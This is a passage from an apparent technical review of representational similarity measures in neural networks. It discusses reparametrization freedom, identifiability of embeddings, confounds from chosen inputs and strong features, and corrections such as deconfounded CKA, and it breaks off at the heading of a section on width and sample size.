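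Cain inserted an invertible map after a hidden layer in two trained image-classification networks, and its inverse in the final classifier. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same while the cosine similarities between representations changed by 0.13 on average. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, they changed by 0.05. In both networks, an input's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change had an average Jaccard overlap of about 0.72. Two lists of ten with that overlap share about 8.4 neighbours, so about 16% of the neighbours changed, rather than the 28% Cain infers. The sizes of these effects depend on the maps Cain chose, and a stronger stretch would have produced larger ones. The experiment didn't measure how far apart two unmodified networks end up.

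### How much freedom an architecture allows

The algebra above assumes that a table of weights comes directly after the representation and that the layer could have produced Vh(x). Nonlinear steps limit which choices of V are possible. The common ReLU step replaces negative values with zero. Multiplying a unit's input by ten also multiplies its output by ten, and the next layer can divide by ten. But if a rotation mixes two units before the ReLU step, the next layer generally can't undo the result. The only freedom left in the activations after a ReLU step is therefore to reorder the units and multiply each by its own positive number. Rescaling units separately still distorts Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, so this restriction does little to fix their values.

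Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the freedom to change internal vectors without changing outputs also varies between parts of the same model. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each attention head computes a query vector and a key vector for every token. These vectors affect the rest of the model only through the inner products of queries with keys. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix Λ and all the keys by the inverse of its transpose preserves every such product, but can change the angle between two keys to almost any value. This change does not affect the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Cosine similarity between keys is therefore arbitrary in a way that cosine similarity between residual-stream vectors is not. Rotary position encoding,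 which many models use to mark the order of tokens, reduces the freedom at queries and keys but does not remove it.

This affects KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by deleting stored keys that have a high cosine similarity to others. KeyDiff could delete different tokens in two versions of a model that have identical outputs. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that the method works well, but they object to explaining its success by the geometry of the keys, because that geometry is not a property of the function the model computes.

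Many transformers divide the residual stream vector by its length before each layer uses it. Rotating all the vectors leaves their lengths unchanged, so the model's weights can compensate for a rotation, which also preserves Euclidean distances. But stretching the vectors changes their lengths by different factors, and no fixed set of weights can correct for this. After the division, the model usually multiplies each unit by a learned factor. The next layer's weights can absorb a change in that factor, so the model's function doesn't determine the distances between activations recorded after the multiplication. Recording them just before the multiplication avoids this problem.

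One objection to this argument is that training produces one particular set of weights, and the distances in that network are facts about it, even if other weights would have given the same outputs. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they say that a researcher who wants to attribute the geometry to anything more general than a single training run has to show that it is stable across runs.

### The dispute over cosine similarity

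Recommender systems were an early case where researchers could work out exactly what training leaves undetermined. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies models that assign a vector, or embedding, to every user and every item. The inner product of a user's vector and an item's vector predicts whether the user will choose the item. Practitioners often judge whether two items are alike by the cosine similarity of their vectors, although training never used that quantity.

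Steck and colleagues compared two training objectives that both reward accurate predictions. The first also penalises large predictions, while the second penalises large user and item vectors separately. Shrinking one dimension tenfold in every item vector and growing it tenfold in every user vector changes neither the predictions nor the first objective. The first objective therefore has infinitely many equally good solutions, with different cosine similarities between items. The same rescaling changes the second objective, because it changes the sizes of the user and item vectors. The second objective's solution is unique up to a rotation, which doesn't affect cosine similarity.

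When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, the first objective permits a rescaling that makes every pair of different items perpendicular, so that each item is similar only to itself. Another permitted rescaling gives quite different similarities for the same items and the same predictions. Real embeddings usually have far fewer dimensions, so Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five clusters, using 50 dimensions. Three permitted rescalings gave very different similarities between the items. The researchers did not score how well each set of similarities recovered the clusters, so the simulation does not show which rescaling is best.

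Earlier work had found that the first objective predicts new data better than the second, so switching to the second isn't an obvious fix. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique cosine similarities from the second objective match what people mean by similarity. They suggest training directly on cosine similarity, or multiplying the user and item vectors back together and comparing the resulting predictions.

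Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the mathematics but blames the training objective. If training requires every item vector to have length 1, rescaling would break that rule, so the freedom to rescale should never arise. Normalising the vectors after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scales have already affected their directions.

The proof that a length constraint removes the freedom to rescale coordinates has a gap, because it does not account for changes in different coordinates that cancel. For example, four items at (±0.707, ±0.707) all have length 1. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.225 and the second by 0.707 keeps each item's squared length at 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, but raises the cosine similarity between (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707) from 0 to 0.5. Bouhsine's constraint applies only to items, so the user vectors' coordinates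 can be divided by the same factors, which leaves every prediction unchanged.

These four items have a special arrangement, and we can work out when the constraint does succeed. A map M preserves the length of an item b if bᵀ(MᵀM − I)b = 0, where I is the identity matrix. In k dimensions, the symmetric matrix MᵀM − I has k(k + 1)/2 free entries, and each item gives one equation. With at least that many items in no special arrangement, every entry must be zero, which leaves only rotations. This takes 1,275 items for 50 dimensions, more than the 1,000 in the simulation by Steck and colleagues, and 295,296 items for 768 dimensions. Ruling out only separate rescalings of the dimensions, the case Bouhsine considers, takes k items. Methods such as CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, normalise both sides of each pair, and this adds further equations.

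Bouhsine is right about most large models that normalise during training, but only for the layer that the objective normalises. Bouhsine concedes that deep networks have a separate problem, because weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and other parts of training affect the scales in each layer. Most studies that compare networks with each other or with a brain use those layers.

### What equal outputs do guarantee

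Because of reparametrization freedom, two models with equal outputs can have representations that differ by an invertible linear map. If the representations could differ by more than that, even CCA, which ignores all such maps, would understate how similar the models are. Identifiability theory, the study of what a model's observable behaviour determines about its internals, rules this out for the last layer of many models.

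The result applies to models that represent an input x by an embedding f(x) and an output y by an unembedding g(y), and that assign y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). The inner products f(x)·g(y) are the logits. Most language models and image classifiers have this form. The theorem also requires diversity, meaning that both the embeddings and the unembeddings vary in every direction of the representation space. This requires more outputs than dimensions. GPT-2 meets that requirement, with about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, but a classifier with ten labels and 512 units in its last layer does not.

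The proof is short. For any reference output y₀,

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

If a second model, with embedding f′ and unembedding g′, gives the same probabilities, then the left-hand side is the same for both. We can choose as many outputs y as there are dimensions, whose differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, and make these differences the columns of a matrix L. The same outputs give a matrix L′ for the second model. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) for every input x. Since L has an inverse, f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x), which is a linear map of f′(x).

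Two models of this kind with equal outputs therefore have a CCA score of 1 if their last layers have the same number of dimensions. Their RDMs can still differ as much as those in the table of three inputs. There is no such theorem for earlier layers, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes finding one as an open problem.

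Separately trained models never have exactly equal outputs, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that models with nearly equal outputs can still have very different embeddings. They measure the difference between outputs by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra loss from using one model's probabilities when the other's are correct. In their first model, the unembeddings all have the same length, and each input's embedding is closest in direction to the unembedding of its own label. They construct a second model by shuffling the labels' directions, which changes which labels are neighbours, and moving each embedding along with its label. Lengthening the unembeddings makes both models more confident in the same labels, so their outputs converge. In one example, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between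 the two models' embeddings stayed at about 0.001.

Two models can be close in KL divergence and still arrange their embeddings differently, because the arrangement depends on the probabilities of wrong labels, which hardly affect the divergence. Suppose one model gives a photograph of a truck a one-in-a-million chance of being a ship and another gives it one in a billion. Almost no test of accuracy would detect the difference, but the natural log probabilities differ by 6.9, and the embeddings have to reflect that.

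Nielsen and colleagues found something similar when they trained the same classifier repeatedly on CIFAR-10, with a last layer of only two dimensions. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another they lay between the cars and the horses. The two runs had nearly equal losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. This shows that models can perform equally well with different representations. However, the KL divergence between the runs' outputs was about 1.1, so the outputs were not close in the sense of the theorem. Two dimensions also crowd the ten classes together so that each can have only a few neighbours, a constraint that a wider layer would not impose.

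In a simpler task with artificial data, networks with wider hidden layers learned more similar outputs and representations. Nielsen and colleagues compared a layer that had two dimensions in every network, so the rise in representational similarity can't come from comparing larger representations.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, found a measure of closeness that does give a guarantee. The logit distance d is the root-mean-square distance between the two models' lists of logits, after centring each list so that it averages zero. They prove that

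mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (m × μ),

where m is the number of dimensions in the embeddings and μ is the variance of one model's logits along the weakest of the m directions in which they vary. With m = 10, d² = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the correlation must be at least 0.9. If the weakest direction has a variance of only 0.05, the bound is 0 and tells us nothing. A direction that barely affects the logits can differ completely between two models without making d large.

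A small KL divergence also implies a small logit distance if every output has a probability of at least τ, but the bound is very loose. The squared distance d² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 possible tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.0001 would then guarantee only that d² is below about 2,300.

Nielsen and colleagues tested the practical difference with distillation, in which a student network learns to copy a teacher's outputs. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, students trained to minimise KL divergence had a mean canonical correlation of 0.52 with their teachers. Students trained to match the logits reached about 0.76 and were slightly more accurate. On artificial pictures of birds, a linear classifier could recover attributes such as crest colour from the logit-trained students but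 did little better than chance with the KL-trained ones. On some datasets, the logit-trained students also had the smaller KL divergence, so part of their advantage may come from copying the teacher better.

Even the logit-distance bound applies only to similarity up to an invertible linear map. It does not guarantee anything about Euclidean distances, which depend on the coordinates that training happens to produce.

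### How training selects the coordinates

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this selection in a linear autoencoder, a model simple enough to solve. The autoencoder compresses an input with one table of weights, the encoder, and reconstructs it with another, the decoder. In the smallest case, the encoder multiplies the input by a number e and the decoder multiplies the result by w. Reconstruction is perfect whenever ew = 1, so e = 2 with w = 0.5 works as well as e = 0.5 with w = 2.

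Suppose training follows the slope of the error in infinitely small steps, a procedure called gradient flow. The slope for e is some factor times w, and the slope for w is the same factor times e. It follows that e² and w² always change at the same rate, so their difference c = e² − w² keeps its starting value throughout training. Substituting w = 1/e gives

e² = (c + √(c² + 4)) / 2.

A run that starts with c = 3 ends with e = 1.82, and a run that starts with c = −3 ends with e = 0.55. The data does not affect these values. With several units, the same formula gives the amounts of stretch in different directions, which depend on the random starting values. Two runs can therefore differ in which inputs they place close together, however many training examples they use.

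Weight decay changes the outcome because it penalises e² + w². For a given product of e and w, that sum is smallest when the two have the same size, so every run ends up with the same balance. Tying the weights (requiring the decoder to be the transpose of the encoder) forces the same balance. Starting from very small weights gives approximately the same balance, because c is then close to zero.

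Experiments on linear autoencoders matched this theory closely. Shi and colleagues set tolerances in advance for calling two runs similar in their nearest neighbours, their relative distances or their CKA. Without regularization (a penalty such as weight decay), 0 of 48 pairs of runs met any of these tolerances at any finite sample size, and 0 of 500 pairs did in the limit of unlimited data. With weight decay, tied weights or small starting weights, runs agreed reliably from 4,096 training examples upwards. The tolerance for CKA was 0.01, so even a pair with a score of 0.98 would fail, and the pairs that failed did not necessarily have unrelated representations. Under all the procedures, runs agreed reliably on the subspace that the representations spanned, which no invertible map can change.

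The choice of objective can also affect distances. Contrastive learning trains a network to give matching inputs, such as two views of the same photograph, more similar representations than unrelated ones. Shi and colleagues compared two contrastive objectives, InfoNCE and the spectral contrastive loss, in an idealised model with a finite set of inputs. They prove that with enough data, a squared distance D under InfoNCE becomes

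2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

under the spectral loss, where t is a setting called the temperature and e is now the base of natural logarithms. For t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5 and 2 become 0.79 and 1.73. The larger is still larger, but the ratio between them has dropped from 4 to 2.2. The two objectives thus agree on the order of all distances but not on their values. Both representations in this model have unit length, so normalising during training, as Bouhsine recommends, doesn't make distances independent of the objective.

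In simulations of this model with up to 2²⁸ examples (about 270 million), none of the 96 pairs matched on the order of all the distances among eight inputs. With 2³⁴ examples (about 17 billion), 94 pairs matched, but the values of the distances still differed by the amount the theorem predicts.

Shi and colleagues had also recorded predictions for ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-5m, a large set of artificial images similar to those in CIFAR-10, and several of these predictions failed. For the autoencoder theory, they looked at nine coordinates in the network's linear final stage.

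| Prediction | In the solvable model | In CIFAR-5m networks |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay makes runs agree on relative distances | Reliable from 4,096 examples | 96 of 96 pairs agreed with 250,000 images |
| Without weight decay, runs do not reliably agree on nearest neighbours | 0 of 48 pairs agreed | 96 of 96 pairs agreed with 250,000 images |
| Small starting weights make agreement reliable | Reliable from 4,096 examples | Fell short with momentum, a common training method |
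| InfoNCE and the spectral loss preserve the same order | 94 of 96 pairs with 2³⁴ examples | 0 of 64 pairs agreed even on nearest neighbours with 500,000 images |

The imbalance between encoder and decoder made distances differ more between the CIFAR-5m runs, and weight decay removed that extra difference. The mechanism therefore exists in trained networks, but it was too weak in these runs to disrupt nearest neighbours. Distances under the two contrastive objectives differed in more than scale, and the theory left out most of that difference. After allowing for a straight-line relation between the two sets of distances, the best order-preserving curve removed only 15% of the remaining mismatch, compared with 100% when the theorem's formula holds exactly.

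These results are the kind of evidence that Yao and colleagues ask for. If two networks have the same design and both use weight decay, it is reasonable to expect similar distances in a final linear stage. The experiments do not justify the same expectation for models with different objectives, or for deep layers between nonlinear steps. Later sections discuss the same paper's work on calibration and neighbour overlap in large pretrained models.

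### Choosing a less arbitrary distance

One response is to use only quantities that no invertible linear map can change. Yao and colleagues list the number of independent directions in a representation, the subspace it spans, and CCA. Angles, linear CKA, nearest-neighbour overlap and effective dimension don't qualify, because stretching the representation unevenly can change all of them. Cain groups CKA with CCA as a method that reduces dependence on coordinates, but CKA is unaffected only by rotation and uniform scaling.

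Restricting the analysis this way means assuming that every direction matters equally, however little the activations vary along it. It also requires many more inputs than units, because Kornblith and colleagues proved that such scores are otherwise meaningless.

An analyst can also choose fixed coordinates. Whitening equalises the variance in every direction, which removes the effect of any invertible map except for a rotation. Cain calls it one gauge choice among many. The result depends on the inputs used to estimate the variance, and whitening amplifies directions that may contain only noise. Comparing whitened systems by their Procrustes angle amounts to CCA, so this choice needs many inputs too. Letting weight decay or normalisation fix the coordinates during training avoids these problems, but relies on the resulting scales being meaningful. It also requires both systems to have been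 trained suitably, which analysts can't arrange for brains or for models they download.

A third possibility is to let the outputs define the distance. In the example with three inputs, the outputs were 2, 3 and 5, and the differences between them are the same for any V. More generally, if δ is the difference between two representations, the squared difference between their outputs is δᵀWᵀWδ. Replacing δ with Vδ and W with WV⁻¹ leaves this unchanged, because the matrix WᵀW, which defines the distance, changes along with the coordinates.

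In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) proposed a causal inner product for measuring distances and angles in language models. It makes two concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, such as the language of a word and whether it refers to a man or a woman. To estimate it, they assume that independent concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary and use the covariance matrix of the unembeddings, C. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* describes the resulting transformation, which whitens the unembeddings. The embeddings are transformed inversely, so the squared distance between two of them becomes δᵀCδ, where δ is their original difference.

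The inner product of δ with a token's unembedding is the change in that token's logit, so δᵀCδ is the variance of the logit changes over the vocabulary. Apart from a constant factor, this variance is the squared distance between the two inputs' centred lists of logits, so no invertible map can change it. Nielsen and colleagues use the same kind of quantity to compare models.

Whether it also reveals how a model organises concepts is less clear. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that applying any invertible map to the unembeddings leaves the output probabilities unchanged if the embeddings are adjusted to compensate. The probabilities alone therefore can't establish that two concepts are perpendicular; that conclusion also requires the assumption about independence. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq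 and colleagues object that perpendicular directions appear practically everywhere, including where they should not. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and whitening can make them more so. This weakens the evidence about concepts but does not affect the use of C for measuring distances.

Fisher information measures distance more locally, by how strongly a small change in an input alters the probabilities of a system's responses. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (2017) uses it to predict which small changes to an image people will find most and least visible. If J is the matrix of derivatives of a model's responses with respect to the pixels, and every unit has independent noise of the same size, the sensitivity to a small change v is proportional to vᵀJᵀJv. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*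 (2024) compares several models' sensitivities around one image and looks for the distortions on which they differ most. All the models take the same pixels as input, so the comparison does not require matching units between models.

However, the noise assumption makes the predicted sensitivities depend on the coordinates again. If V stretches the responses, JᵀJ becomes JᵀVᵀVJ, and the sensitivities change. As with Mahalanobis distance, they stay the same only if V stretches the noise too. An ordinary network has no noise to measure, and assuming equal noise in every unit means treating the model's current coordinates as the correct ones.

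Using the output probabilities as the source of randomness solves this problem. For a language model's last layer, the Fisher information is again a covariance matrix of unembeddings, but each token counts in proportion to the probability the model gives it. For small changes, half the squared distance is the KL divergence, so improbable outputs have little effect on it. Suppose a classifier has ten labels and gives "ship" a probability of one in a million. If two inputs differ only by 6.9 in the logit of "ship", the squared distance between them is about 4.3 when all labels count equally and about 0.00005 when they count by probability. Equal weighting suits an analyst who wants to know what the representation contains about ships, while weighting by probability suits one who wants to predict the model's answers. Both distances depend on the list of possible outputs, and both miss differences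 that don't affect those outputs.

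## How the chosen inputs and the strongest features drive the score

The correlation between two RDMs depends on the inputs as well as the two systems, so different inputs can give a completely different score even if neither system changes.

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) show this with two systems defined by formulas. Every input is a point with two coordinates. In the first system, the similarity between two responses depends only on the straight-line distance between the inputs. In the second, it depends only on the angle between the inputs at the origin.

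Dujmović and colleagues drew one set of inputs from clusters centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1), and another from clusters centred on (1, 1) and (8, 8). The centres are 9.9 apart in both sets, but the angle between them is 76 degrees in the first and zero in the second. The distance-based and angle-based systems therefore both separate the clusters in the first set, and their tables of similarities correlate strongly. In the second set only the distance-based system separates them, and the correlation is low. The paper calls the high score between unlike systems a "mimic effect" and its dependence on the inputs a "modulation effect". Neither score is wrong, because no single degree of similarity between the two systems holds for all inputs.

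### Features that vary together

A mimic effect can occur whenever two features vary together in the inputs. Suppose one system responds only to an object's shape and another only to how shiny its surface is. A light bulb and a glossy balloon are alike in both respects, and a dog differs from them in both. On images like these, the two RDMs match even though the systems respond to different features. Dujmović and colleagues call this a second-order confound because it reproduces the distances between categories as well as predicting which category an image belongs to, as an ordinary confound does.

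The test of this idea used VGG-16, a standard image network, and the ten classes of CIFAR-10. One version of the network learned from ordinary images. The others learned from images that each had a single coloured pixel added, in a location that indicated the class. These networks classified images perfectly when the pixel was present and performed near chance without it, so they had learned almost nothing about the objects.

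In one condition, the distances between the ten pixel locations correlated at over 0.90 with the distances between classes in the ordinary network. When the test images contained the pixels, the RSA score between that condition's network and the ordinary one was close to the score between two ordinary networks. Layouts with locations unrelated or inversely related to the class distances gave much lower scores, although those networks relied on the pixel just as heavily. All the scores were low on images without these pixels.

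The macaque comparison from the first section worked the same way. It used recorded responses to 3,200 images in eight categories, and the cue was a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels. Networks that relied on well-placed patches did not score significantly differently from normally trained networks (p = 0.38). That comparison averaged the images in each category, which left only 28 distances between categories. When all 3,200 images were compared individually, the patch networks scored higher than the normal ones, according to the supplement to *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, an earlier version of the paper.

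Dujmović and colleagues arranged the patches to fit the macaque RDM, so a network that preserved the distances between patches was almost certain to match it. This makes the macaque result less surprising than it sounds. The monkeys also never saw the patches, because the recordings came from an earlier experiment. The result proves that a network can score highly while using an entirely different strategy, but not how often this happens by accident.

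A further experiment with human brain data addresses part of this objection. Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels by hand according to the categories' hierarchy, without consulting the brain's RDM. Pixels for animals and people were closer to each other than to those for inanimate objects, and pixels for faces were close together. On 92 images, these networks again scored about as well against the human inferior temporal cortex as normally trained networks (p = 0.65), while random locations gave significantly lower scores. Any feature that follows the same hierarchy could have a similar effect. It is easy to imagine such features in real photographs, since dogs and cats resemble each other more than they resemble ships in colour and texture as well as in shape. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that mistaken inferences are "not just possible but also probable", but acknowledge that their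 simulations can't show whether a confound produced any published result, which would require finding the confound.

### Choosing inputs that separate the hypotheses

Better inputs can separate the hypotheses. If the images include matt balls and shiny statues of dogs, shape and shininess no longer vary together, and the two systems' RDMs differ. Dujmović and colleagues recommend choosing such images, testing on more varied datasets, and using "controversial stimuli", which are images chosen because rival models make conflicting predictions about them. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues later argued in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024) that researchers must manipulate images to remove the confounds.

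If shape and shininess vary together throughout the population of images, drawing more images from the same source isn't enough to separate their effects on the score. The resampling that Schütt and colleagues recommend isn't enough either, because the two features will vary together in nearly every resample and the misleading score will look stable.

Existing recordings sometimes allow a controlled test. The macaque images show objects in random poses on random backgrounds, so Malhotra and Bowers (2024) could test which part of the image let networks predict the neural responses. A good proportion of the score came from the backgrounds, although researchers had used that score to judge models of object recognition. The test used fitted predictions rather than RSA, but an RDM built from the same images would include the backgrounds too.

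Controlled images solve the problem only for features that the researcher thinks to control. A natural photograph has too many features and combinations of features for anyone to vary them all independently. RSA supports firmer conclusions when the researcher derives one RDM from an explicit hypothesis, such as "responses differ only in the brightness of the image", and compares it with the measured one. A mismatch then counts directly against the hypothesis. When both RDMs come from complicated systems, a match does not show which shared or confounded features produced it.

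### Whether scores carry over between datasets

These experiments used networks trained to rely on a planted cue, but the effect of dataset choice can be measured in ordinary models. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) compared 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. They computed linear CKA for every pair of models on each dataset, which gave 2,016 scores per dataset. They then correlated these scores between all 253 pairs of datasets.

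The average correlation was 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.12, so the scores on one dataset account for somewhat more than half of the variance in the scores on another. Two models that are unusually similar on one set of images will probably be unusually similar on another, but there are many exceptions. The correlation also overstates how well an individual score carries over, because it doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores. If every pair of models scored 0.4 lower on medical scans than on holiday photographs, the correlation would still be 1.

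Pairs with middling similarity varied most between datasets. Part of this must come from the scale, since a pair that averages close to 0 or 1 has little room to vary. CKA with a narrow RBF kernel and RSA with rank correlation gave similar average scores to linear CKA, so the variation isn't specific to linear CKA. Image content mattered a great deal. Datasets of varied everyday objects agreed well with each other, but a dataset of aircraft and two of medical images agreed with almost none of the rest.

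How well the scores carried over also depended on how the models learned. Self-supervised models, which learn from unlabelled images by tasks such as matching two views of the same photograph, had the most consistent similarities, among themselves and with other models. Similarities between supervised models, which learn to assign labels, and image–text models such as CLIP were the least consistent. Architecture had little effect, and model size had only a modest effect.

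Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a representation to particular categories, which makes it less predictable on images outside those categories. The choice of layer could also explain the result, because they usually took the self-supervised representations from a different kind of layer, perhaps one less closely tied to the model's task. Another possible explanation is that self-supervised training methods differ greatly, and a wider range of scores within a group tends by itself to raise correlations. The amount of training data is also hard to separate from the objective, because only image–text models had learned from the largest datasets.

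The dataset also affected whether models with similar representations performed similarly. On datasets with a single kind of subject, such as flowers, pairs of models with high CKA had similar accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs, the relation was weak, and many accurate models had quite different representations. Ciernik and colleagues conclude that support for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis depends on which images researchers use.

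### Similarity already present in the inputs

Two networks can also score highly because both preserve similarities already present in their inputs. Two nearly identical photographs produce nearly identical activations in the early layers of almost any network, including an untrained one. If two RDMs each correlate at 0.9 with the distances between the raw images, and have nothing else in common, they will correlate at 0.81 with each other. Laakso and Cottrell checked for this in their colour networks by comparing the input encodings. The risk is greater with image networks because they usually all receive the same pixels.

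In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two "random" networks by adding a large amount of noise to every weight of a trained image network. On 20 CIFAR-10 images, the first layers of the two random networks had a CKA of 0.99, while those of the trained network and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10 had a CKA of only 0.95.

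Their correction subtracts what the inputs can explain. If K is a network's table of similarities between inputs and K⁰ is the same table computed from the pixels, the corrected table is

K − αK⁰,

where the number α makes the remaining entries as small as possible, in the least-squares sense. The analyst corrects both networks' tables and compares what is left. For CKA there is an extra step, because the remainder may not be a valid table of inner products and needs a small adjustment. The correction lowered the score for the random networks to 0.43 and that for the related networks to 0.72, which restores the expected order.

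In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared a network trained on ImageNet with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and counted how many of these pairs scored higher than pairs of random networks. They divided the networks into eight blocks of layers and made the random networks by either adding noise or shuffling the weights. In the fourth block, ordinary CKA identified none of the trained pairs against the noisy networks and 28% against the shuffled ones. Corrected CKA identified all of them in both cases, but at most 4% from the fifth block onward. Correcting RSA helped mainly in the first two blocks.

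Cui and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers of the two kinds of network may really differ, since ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different classes. The method also assumes that pixel similarity contributes linearly to a network's similarities, which becomes less plausible with depth. Subtracting the previous layer's similarities instead of pixel similarity helped in the deeper blocks, but it discards whatever the two networks had in common up to that point.

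Cui and colleagues trained a language model further on one of four languages and expected it to change more when the language was less like English. Corrected CKA followed this pattern closely, with a rank correlation of 0.92, while ordinary CKA gave −0.36. But the correction barely raised the average correlation between similarity and accuracy on distorted images, from 0.139 to 0.145.

Whether to subtract input similarity depends on what the analyst wants to measure. Two random networks that preserve pixel distances have similar geometries, so a score of 0.99 correctly measures how alike their responses are, but it is poor evidence that they have learned the same thing. The correction also removes only the kind of similarity that the analyst specifies. Pixel distances would not capture the confound between shape and shininess, because capturing it requires comparing objects.

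### Strong and weak features

Even when the inputs are well chosen and no features vary together, the score can be misleading if one feature produces much larger differences in activation than another. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) studied this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, using networks for which they knew exactly which features mattered.

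Their simplest network receives 32 zeros and ones and outputs two features of them. The easy feature is the value of one particular input, and the hard one is whether the sum of four other inputs is odd. After training, the network computed both perfectly on new examples. Each output is a weighted sum of the same layer's activations, so the two features have the same role from that point on. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one only about 5%.

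To confirm that the network used both features, Lampinen and colleagues computed the difference between the average responses with and without each feature. Adding or subtracting this difference changed the answer about that feature, and affected the other answer only when the change was extremely large. Much smaller changes were enough to alter the answer about the hard feature. As with the stretched unit in the four-photograph example, the difference in strength could matter in a noisy brain, but it doesn't make this network's answers less accurate.

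Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, and that feature's share of the variance kept growing while the network learned the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the imbalance shrank but did not disappear. Two networks that give the same answers can therefore have different geometries only because they learned the features in a different order.

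The rest of the gap arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can compute "exactly one of X and Y" as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X". These methods leave different intermediate results in the activations. Lampinen and colleagues also measured the variance explained by every combination of the four relevant inputs, which includes all these intermediate results. The gap disappeared by this measure when the hard feature came first in training.

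Features that were rare in the data also accounted for less of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to rare features having less influence during training, but some of the effect follows from how variance is calculated. If a feature is present in a fraction *p* of the inputs and moves the average response by a distance *d*, it contributes *p*(1 − *p*)*d*² to the variance. For the same *d*, a feature present in 10% of inputs contributes 0.09*d*², and one present in half of them contributes 0.25*d*². A feature's share of the variance therefore depends on both the network and the analyst's choice of inputs.

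Eight pictures, each with one, two, three or four dots on a dark or a light background, can show how this affects a similarity score. Suppose one unit of a network is 0 or 3 depending on the background, and another is 0 or 1 depending on whether the number of dots is odd or even. The background then accounts for 90% of the variance. A second network has the same background unit, but its other unit records whether there are more than two dots. A third has only the background unit, and a fourth has only the odd/even unit. The table compares the first network with each of the others, using Euclidean distances, Pearson correlation and linear CKA.

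| First network compared with | RDM correlation, all eight pictures | CKA, all eight pictures | RDM correlation, four dark pictures | CKA, four dark pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background and more than two dots | 0.90 | 0.99 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Background only | 0.97 | 0.99 | Undefined | Undefined |
| Odd/even only | 0.03 | 0.11 | 1 | 1 |

With all eight pictures, the first network looks almost identical to one that can't tell odd from even, and almost unrelated to one that makes exactly the same odd/even distinction. Using only the dark pictures holds the strong feature constant, so the weak one can affect the score. The network with only a background unit then gives the same response to every picture, so no score can be computed for it.

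Trained networks show the same pattern. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) used RSA to compare networks trained on both an easy and a hard task with networks trained on only one of them. The two-task networks looked very similar to the easy-task networks and very different from the hard-task ones. Networks trained only on the hard task didn't look particularly similar to each other, which would make sense if each had found its own way to compute the answer. In another experiment, networks trained on several hard tasks were less similar to each other than to networks trained on several easy tasks, even though only the networks trained on hard tasks could do them.

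Simple features did not always dominate in the 2024 experiments, which makes their influence harder for analysts to correct. Ordinary convolutional networks represented colour, the easiest feature to learn, most strongly. ResNets, which add shortcuts between layers, represented shape most strongly, although shape was the hardest feature for both kinds of network. In the networks trained on zeros and ones, moderate dropout (switching off random units during training) combined with the Adam training method slightly favoured the hard feature. When pictures contained several objects and the networks also had to judge whether two of them matched, the imbalance between features had mostly disappeared by the layer before the output.

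Changing the similarity measure is of limited help. Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases with cosine similarity, and they argue that measures which match individual units have the same weakness if they rely on correlations between units' activity. Giving every direction equal weight, as CCA does, stops the strong feature from dominating but also counts directions that have no effect on behaviour. In Lampinen and colleagues' two-answer network, only two directions affect behaviour. Intervening on activations shows whether a feature matters, but researchers usually choose which features to test by looking for strong signals, so they may never test the weak ones.

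Another approach is to compare the systems on a particular task. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) decodes a decision about each input from each system's activity and correlates the decisions across inputs. The score then depends on the information relevant to that classification, however small its share of the variance. It still depends on which task the analyst picks. In the dot example, a readout of odd and even would distinguish the first network from the second and third, while a readout of the background would give the same answers for all three.

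## How width and sample size inflate the score

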